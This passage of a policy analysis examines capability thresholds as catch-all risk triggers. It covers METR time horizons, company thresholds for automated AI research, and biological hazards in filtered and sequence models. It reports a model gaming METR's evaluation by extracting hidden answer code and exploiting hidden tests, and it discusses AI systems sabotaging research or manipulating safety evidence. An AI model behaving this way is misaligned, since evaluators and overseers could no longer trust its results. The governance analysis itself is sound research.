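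The checkpoint seems to have led to very little. Anthropic had already applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution against help with chemical and biological weapons, and had begun testing for automated research by then. The autonomy tests in the Opus 4.6 card all concern software engineering or AI research, so they do not show what the search for "any additional risks" involved.

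Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, but when it released Opus 4.5, it had already promised such reports for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It also had doubts about whether Opus 4.6 was still below its higher threshold for automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based that judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the autonomy tests.

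The 2–8 hour checkpoint is not one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Its history is weak evidence about whether a time-horizon trigger works, because the main protection it required was already in place for a danger on the list.

### Which dangers grow with the horizon

Some dangers require an AI system to work independently for a long time. To spread copies of itself, for example, a system would have to find computers, get access to them and recover from its mistakes. METR's long tasks require similar persistence. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

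Sabotage, automated research and long hacking campaigns should therefore become more feasible as the horizon grows. METR has used the horizon to judge such dangers. In November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with the trend, and METR concluded that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or replicating on its own.

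A model's time horizon does not indicate whether it can give a single piece of harmful advice. A pharmacist may need one minute to say which two medicines are deadly together, and METR's method would count only that minute, not the pharmacist's years of training. A model with a very short horizon could give the same answer. If the unlisted danger is something a model can do in one reply, a threshold of two or eight hours would not be a useful trigger for it.

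Horizons also differ greatly between fields. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, wrote in January 2026 that horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon of about five hours in software would correspond to three to seven minutes of visual computer use. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

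These gaps are less damaging for a catch-all than they look. Software is one of the fields in which models are strongest, so they will usually reach a limit on software tasks before they become capable in weaker fields, which gives early warnings along with some false alarms. The measure fails if a dangerous ability develops faster than software skill. Separate horizons for each field would have the same weakness as Epoch AI's domain indices, since an unlisted danger might belong to none of the fields.

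Task length does not always predict how hard a task is for a model, even within software. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. The price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs, and Kwa did not know why price and success rate were unrelated.

### A reliable trend and unreliable readings

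Kwa wrote his list of limits because he thought people were overstating the precision of METR's figures and drawing conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

He also corrected several common misreadings:

- A five-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for five hours. It refers to how long a person would take, and models usually finish much faster.
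- It does not mean people can safely delegate every task shorter than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- Doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

High success rates are hard to measure. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is almost meaningless. Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has in its whole suite. The 80% figure is weak too. METR fits one curve with only two adjustable numbers to all the results, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

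Kwa still defended the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled every six or seven months. A twofold error in one model's horizon matters little to that trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours. But a trigger depends on the measurement for a single model, which Kwa trusted least.

The trend can still help a regulator prepare. A time horizon has to double twice to go from two hours to eight. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, so a developer that began preparing at two hours would have roughly 13 months at the slower pace, or 6 months at the faster one, before its models reached eight. But these estimates depend on which tasks METR uses. When it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks that month, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

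In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much other choices affected its results. The table shows how those choices would change Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon. The last three rows apply METR's percentage estimates for leading models to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7.2 hours |
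| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Count every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours |
| Use another reasonable curve | As low as 7.8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 8.4 hours (plausibly 4.8 to 12) |

Under an eight-hour limit, some of these choices would determine whether the model was covered. METR said most of the reasonable variations lowered recent 50% horizons but generally left them within the published intervals. It considered task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

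The result for short tasks is especially awkward for a legal limit, because a developer could bring a model under one set at ten hours by improving the model. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails an easy task, which makes the fitted curve shallower and pushes the 50% point further out. If it never failed tasks under 15 minutes, it would be a strictly better model, but its measured horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9.

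Regulators could reduce this problem by using the same steepness for every model, though that would not solve the shortage of long tasks. METR found that using a shared steepness also gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit.

### Beyond the longest tasks

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people successfully completing five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimated task length at which it would succeed half the time depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

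METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), partly because it left no data for several of the long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

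The next table applies fixed limits to METR's central estimates. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 suite and predate METR's correction to its method.

| Model | 50% horizon | Over 2 hours? | Over 8 hours? | Over 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
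| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A two-hour limit clearly classifies every model here, but it no longer distinguishes between leading models. It could still be used to select models for open-ended testing. Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded an eight-hour limit, although the intervals make this less certain than the table suggests. The 40-hour limit might suit a regulator concerned about AI systems that can do a week's work, but METR's suite cannot show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds it.

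If METR counts cheating as failure, a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and is more likely to stay below the limit, even though a tendency to get around restrictions is a good reason to examine it more closely. Counting cheating as success would instead overstate what the model can do, because finding an answer key doesn't show that it can do 270 hours of work. A regulator could report cheating separately and let a high rate trigger an investigation, whatever the model's horizon.

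METR relied on other evidence to assess GPT-5.6 Sol, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. These suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research, so METR did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

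METR also measures models too irregularly for a law to depend on its results without further arrangements. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR chooses which models to measure. Its chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR does not seem to have published a new horizon after its GPT-5.6 Sol report in June 2026. Before release, a developer would need to know who would run the test and what would happen if the result was "at least 16 hours".

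## Automated AI research as a threshold in company safety policies

METR uses long tasks partly to judge whether AI systems could automate AI research. Several companies have a threshold for automated AI research in their safety policies, and it is the most explicit catch-all in those policies. It concerns how fast AI improves rather than a particular kind of harm, as most of their other thresholds do, and companies attach safeguards to it without knowing what the improved systems will be able to do.

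Anthropic explains the reasoning most openly. Its July 2026 policy sets a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, the company tests only for automated AI research, which probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess. It warns that automating this field could make every other threat on its list "(and more)" develop very quickly, and "and more" covers dangers that it has not named.

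### A cause of danger or a sign of ability

Anthropic gave two reasons when it first added a research threshold in October 2024. Automated research could create new dangers by bringing rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate risks. It might also be an early warning that the system could already automate research in other fields.

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) makes both arguments in more detail. He uses "tripwire" for a capability that should trigger strong, possibly costly safeguards that a developer has agreed to in advance. Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, two hacking, one persuasion and one AI research. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

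His argument about causes starts with the size of research teams. In 2024, the top teams at the leading companies probably had a few hundred researchers and engineers each. If an AI model could do their jobs, running many copies of it might be like hiring hundreds of thousands more. Progress could then become so fast that AI systems far surpassed people at important tasks, or developed dangerous goals as research methods changed. A country or company that was a few months ahead could have vastly more capable systems than anyone else.

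Karnofsky also expects AI systems to master AI research before most other kinds of research. Developers want their models to be good at it, experiments give quick results, and little of the work is physical. He would therefore prioritize testing for this ability even if automated research never sped up AI progress. Such tests would also show whether AI systems can work together on long projects and handle unexpected problems.

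The two arguments support different kinds of catch-all. If automated research causes the danger, the danger appears in later models that the automated researchers help build, so the warning comes first almost by definition, even if nobody knows in advance what the danger will be. If automated research is only a sign of danger, the warning comes in time only if research skill develops before the dangerous ability, and nobody can check this for a danger nobody has identified.

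Automation could also be dangerous without making AI improve any faster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants worried that people would have less time to respond to new abilities, and also that researchers would understand less of what their own companies were doing. They disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, is possible and justifies preparing now.

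### Where companies have set the threshold

Anthropic's May 2025 policy set two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The upper one was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, meaning the world's most capable model gained as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

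Anthropic estimated the average by multiplying three yearly gains:

**4.2 (more compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35**

Two such years would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. If the last factor, an informal estimate, were 2, the yearly gain would be about 24-fold, and the threshold would fall to about 550-fold.

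OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has two for machine-learning research. The table lists them with Anthropic's earlier levels and Karnofsky's tripwire. Google DeepMind uses security levels defined by RAND, an American think tank, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
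| Anthropic 2025, lower level | AI can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | Protection of model weights against non-state thieves, and a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptably low |
| Anthropic 2025, upper level | About 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year | Protection against state thieves at least, and probably a similar written case |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's High standard of security |
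| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | RAND security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost | RAND security level 4 |
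| Karnofsky | AI can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or progress becomes dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 | Security against well-resourced spies, a plan to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour, and preparation for a wide range of other risks |

A threshold set at replacing a junior researcher is much lower than one set at replacing a whole team. OpenAI's fivefold acceleration is also a much higher threshold than the doubling in Anthropic's upper level, although a superhuman research agent would be enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level without it.

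### Anthropic's doubling test

By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced its two levels with a single threshold that it can cross in either of two ways:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five;
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, meaning the rate without significant help from AI. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate that developers sustained over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for much of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

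Doubling the rate of progress does not mean doubling the yearly gain in effective compute. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, two years of progress in one would be:

**9 × 9 = 81**

The result depends heavily on what counts as a normal year. An 81-fold gain in a year is twice as fast as a baseline of 9-fold, but only about 1.24 times as fast as Anthropic's 2025 baseline of 35-fold (ln 81 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 1.24). Anthropic gives the 9-fold figure only as an example, and its policy does not fix a baseline.

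In July, Anthropic also decided that AI progress would not cross the threshold if it stayed at its usual speed, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI systems doing research. Its reason was that slowing from other causes might continue to cancel out the help from AI.

For example, suppose progress without AI would have fallen from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, and AI researchers bring it back up to 9-fold. They have doubled the rate of progress, since a 9-fold gain would otherwise take two years, but the doubling test does not count this. By then, people at the company could understand much less of its research than before. The other test, replacing all research staff, would apply only at the very end of this process.

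Anthropic describes the threshold as an attempt to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company revised the definition in April and July 2026.

### What happens after the threshold

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans for this level of AI include:

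- ambitious research on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems;
- systematic tests of how Claude behaves and how well the safeguards against misuse work;
- public reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

Several of these measures could help against a danger nobody has named. Complete logs might reveal that an AI system was doing something its developers had not thought to test for, and better security would reduce any harm that begins with a stolen model.

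Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive, and the chance that the AI systems have dangerous goals. Because AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence, developers should also consider whether those systems manipulated it.

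Anthropic's commitment to meet these standards depends on its competitors. If it had crossed the threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would delay development, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures, it would also delay until its own were at least as good. Otherwise, crossing the threshold would not oblige it to stop. As written, OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level is simpler and stronger.

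Companies often use new models for research before releasing them, so a threshold that applied only at release could miss most of the automation. Anthropic must publish a new analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose research or sabotage risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, even if the model has not crossed the full threshold.

### What the companies have measured

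In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had from 2021 to 2025.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, which Toner and colleagues also mention, is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

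Anthropic's models have also done well on some less tidy research. IFP, an American think tank, describes a project in which the models proposed and tested ideas for an unsolved problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. The result is impressive, but it comes from one problem and a comparison with only two people.

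None of these results has led Anthropic to declare that it has crossed its research threshold. In its August Risk Report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but probably had not doubled its speed. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it found no sustained doubling of the rate of progress.

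Measurements of the overall pace of AI progress conflict. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If Epoch AI is right, AI systems took over a large share of Anthropic's research within months without visibly changing how fast the best models improved.

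### Why more automation need not double progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains part of this. Speeding up one part of a process makes the whole process faster only until the other parts hold it back. If AI takes over a share f of the original working time and does that part s times as fast, the overall speed rises by a factor of:

**1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)**

The next table assumes that AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people did. Research also needs compute for experiments, so the last column adds the assumption that progress grows only with the square root of research speed when compute stays the same. Both assumptions are illustrative.

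| Share of working time automated | Research speed | Rate of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 2.6 times |

On these assumptions, AI could do 80% of the work and still not quite double the rate of progress. Even if AI did its share instantly, automating 26% of the working time would raise research speed by only about 35%, since 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35. The first row is not an estimate of Anthropic's research speed, because the company's 26% is not really a share of working time and Claude also helps with research that people lead.

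Code output is especially misleading as a measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law. Eight times as much code can also include work that nobody would previously have thought worth doing.

It does not follow that progress will stay slow. Each speed-up could produce better AI researchers, which then produce the next speed-up. Toner and colleagues describe four ways this could go:

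- AI removes each bottleneck as it appears, and progress accelerates until people have almost no part in the research.
- AI automates more and more of the work, but each further improvement becomes so hard to find that capabilities level off.
- Some tasks resist automation, so people remain closely involved and continue to limit the pace.
- Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

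All four are compatible with a sharp rise in Anthropic's index. In the table, going from 80% to 95% automation nearly doubles research speed, so a company close to full automation could speed up its research abruptly after years of modest gains.

### Developers grade themselves

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind its automation index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each decide whether they have crossed their own thresholds. A company that crosses one may have to spend more on security or slow down, so it has an incentive to decide that it hasn't.

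Anthropic relied mainly on staff surveys to judge Claude Opus 4.6, but such surveys are a weak check. In its review of that judgement, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Oxford, adds that people may overrate a tool because it is new and may underrate it later, once they are used to it and expect more.

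Anthropic now lets other people examine its judgement. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report in full. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of any report and must approve the reviewers. But an outside review is automatic only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold and the published version leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly judged a model to be below the threshold, that mistake would not lead to an outside review unless the Trust asked for one.

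Regulators can't easily fill the gap. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures for evidence about automated research. Early transparency laws do not focus on this research.

### A warning that may come late

Anthropic might not detect a doubling in the rate of progress until some time after it began. Ho and colleagues' method, for example, usually took two or three months to detect a simulated doubling. At the doubled rate, a three-month delay would allow as much progress as six months at the earlier rate before any new safeguards began.

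METR similarly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so it can work earlier if the company forecasts well. But a forecast gives the company more room for judgement, and experts disagree about what drives AI progress. The workshop participants also warned that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few outside signs until the new systems began to operate in the world.

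Lower thresholds would give more warning. Anthropic acknowledges that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. Its 2025 policy had an entry-level researcher threshold, preceded by the checkpoint for 2–8 hour software tasks. The current policy has neither. Its threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage from sensitive positions covers some of the same risk, but only when the systems have extensive access and people rely on them heavily.

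### Whether research skill carries over to other fields

The argument that automated research is a sign of broader ability depends on how well AI systems transfer what they learn from one field to another. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that a system capable of excellent AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected it to need costly new data and training for each field.

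Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two questions. One is how much data a system needs to learn a new task. A system that learns from a few examples could quickly move from AI research to energy or weapons, while one that needs a great deal of data could not do so until somebody collected it. The other is how much trial and error a field requires. Even the best experts often cannot solve a problem by thinking alone, and must run one experiment to learn what the next should be. Computer simulations and automated laboratories may shorten the process, but in most fields nobody knows by how much.

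Biology often requires slow physical experiments, so an AI system that excels at AI research might be of limited use there at first. Persuasion depends on how people respond, which a system may not learn from writing training code. In both cases, a system could cross the research threshold well before the danger appeared, which would be a false alarm at first but would leave time to prepare.

A worse failure could occur if a system became dangerously persuasive, or useful for some kind of biological work, while people still led most AI research. The system would not cross the threshold, and only a specific test would reveal the danger. Karnofsky deals with this by giving persuasion and biological weapons their own tripwires, but an unlisted danger cannot have one.

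These difficulties matter less if automated research is the cause of the danger. AI systems that are rapidly improving AI could also work on learning from less data or on better simulations. However, Toner and colleagues think companies could conceivably automate AI research fully and still lack the data to use the resulting systems well in other fields. That delay could give governments time to respond.

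### Better measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research and its effects, because no single measure tracks it closely enough. This table lists some of those that would add the most information beyond code counts and benchmark scores.

| Measure | What a change might mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI suggests more automation | A change in company priorities could cause the same shift |
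| Defects in AI-generated code and analysis, at each level of human review | More defects suggest that review is not keeping up | Companies may define defects differently, and ordinary checks miss some |
| Incidents in which AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | More incidents suggest a greater need for supervision | AI systems may evade detection |
| Number of researchers | A fall may mean that AI is replacing them | People can become more valuable until automation is complete, so numbers may rise |
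| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A large, sustained fall suggests faster progress | It does not show whether AI caused the improvement |

They would also record which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and how much AI contributes to major decisions such as starting a training run. If AI played a larger part in such decisions while defects in its work increased, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Companies could also compare gains in safety teams with those in other teams to see whether safety research was falling behind.

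Several of these measures suit a catch-all better than the doubling test does. Defects, sabotage attempts and unapproved actions can be signs that people are losing control of research even if AI is improving at its normal pace, and companies can track them without naming the danger that might result. But the most informative figures are often the ones companies least want to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

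Better data may still not settle how close full automation is. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering, through running experiments, to having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they warn that evidence of progress on them may appear only shortly before full automation. People who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can also explain the same result differently. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed poor software that developers would soon fix.

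IFP sees this disagreement as a reason to agree on thresholds in advance. People who expect AI research to stall lose little by accepting strict duties at a level they think no company will reach, while people who expect an explosion get those duties in place before it starts. The agreement works only if both sides trust whoever decides that a company has crossed the threshold, and at present each company decides this for itself.

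## Biological hazards in models of modest general capability

A general trigger warns of an unlisted danger only if that danger grows as models become more capable overall. Biology is a good test because almost every company lists it, so researchers have studied it closely. Ren and colleagues found that models with better general scores also tended to know more about dangerous biology, but this correlation doesn't show that the two must rise together.

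### Removing dangerous knowledge from a general model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models that were alike except for the biology in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the full dataset. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats, in one or two steps:

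1. A program looked for words from a list of biological terms. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, stayed in.
2. The researchers either removed all the remaining documents or used a small classifier to pick out harmless ones to keep.

The whole process added less than 1% to the training compute. The table compares the unfiltered model with two of the filtered models. The questions in the first two rows cover biology that could be relevant to weapons but is not itself dangerous to publish. Guessing would score 25% on both.

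| Test | No filter | Keyword filter throughout | Keyword filter, plus classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strictest filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing when the model could not compare the answers, but on the multiple-choice questions the same model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the benchmark.

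Neither training compute nor a general capability index would distinguish these models. Each took about 3.1 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 1/300 of the EU's threshold, and their general scores are within a few points of each other.

The filtering was also hard to undo. Other safeguards for downloadable models usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps on threat-related text.

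Filtering gave much less protection against information supplied at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model with web search could find such text. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool, so the model might add little, though it could still help by explaining text a beginner would not understand. An extra safeguard, applied after training, stopped the filtered models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

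The models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to help with an attack. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future research.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge. If so, we can learn little from their results about an unlisted danger that comes from how a model behaves.

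### Specialised models without general ability

Some models have advanced biological skills but almost no general ability. Biological-sequence models learn from strings of DNA or protein much as language models learn from text. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes two common training methods. ESM2, a protein model, predicts hidden parts of a sequence from the parts around them. Evo, a DNA model, predicts each part from those before it, which makes it well suited to producing new sequences.

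ESM3, a successor to ESM2, works with a protein's sequence, shape and function together. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest. It cannot hold a conversation, answer a question from MMLU or attempt METR's software tasks, so it can't be scored on a general capability index.

A model can design a working virus without being able to follow a written instruction. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, used two such models, Evo 1 and its successor Evo 2, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. They were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria but not people.

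Sequence models also fall below the general compute thresholds. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, so the usual rule puts its training compute at 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, put ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 floating-point operations. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but training that version on the 771 billion tokens they report would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

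| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California and New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| ESM3, smallest version | About 6.5 × 10^21 | No | No | No |

The 10^23 column matters because President Biden's executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data. This threshold was a thousand times lower than the order's general one and would have covered the largest versions of Evo 2 and ESM3.

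The lower threshold made sense because a sequence model can lead its field with far less compute than a leading chat model needs. But officials could set it only because they already had biology in mind, so it was part of a list of specific domains, not a catch-all. It would also probably have missed the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download.

### The gap in the EU's rules

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The Act's strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines give two signs that a model is general-purpose:

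- its training used more than 10^23 operations;
- it can generate language as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose language as its test of generality because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The test is sensible, but it excludes protein models, however hazardous their capabilities. The American order used a training compute threshold of 10^23 operations to bring biological models under its rules, although the EU's language test keeps them out at the same threshold.

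The Commission can designate models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, but only if they count as general-purpose. The Act is ambiguous about whether biological models do, since Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of data for the Commission to consider.

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3, and revise its guidelines. Amending the Act so that systemic risk no longer depends on generality would be more robust but much slower.

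### How much sequence models add to the risk

Researchers disagree about how much these models matter in practice. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based their ratings on the model's documentation, not experiments, and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They also cite a 2025 review by Peppin and colleagues, who considered current biological tools unlikely to add to real-world risk, as well as researchers who think AI will very probably give attackers significant help.

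A hypothetical calculation shows how both sides could accept the same facts. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of seven independent steps, so the overall chance is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises four of those chances to 60%, the overall chance doubles to about 1.6%. But if one of the three steps the tool doesn't help with has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the tool raises the overall chance from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 31,000. The risk still doubles, but the absolute increase is much smaller. Experts who disagree about how hard the hardest step is will therefore disagree about how much risk the tool adds.

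As general models get better at coding, they could also make specialised biological tools easier to obtain, even if they know little biology themselves. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation of whether coding agents can recreate published biological tools from limited information. Some developers withhold details of a tool partly to prevent misuse, and AISI expects agents to get better at working around this.

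### Test scores and practical help

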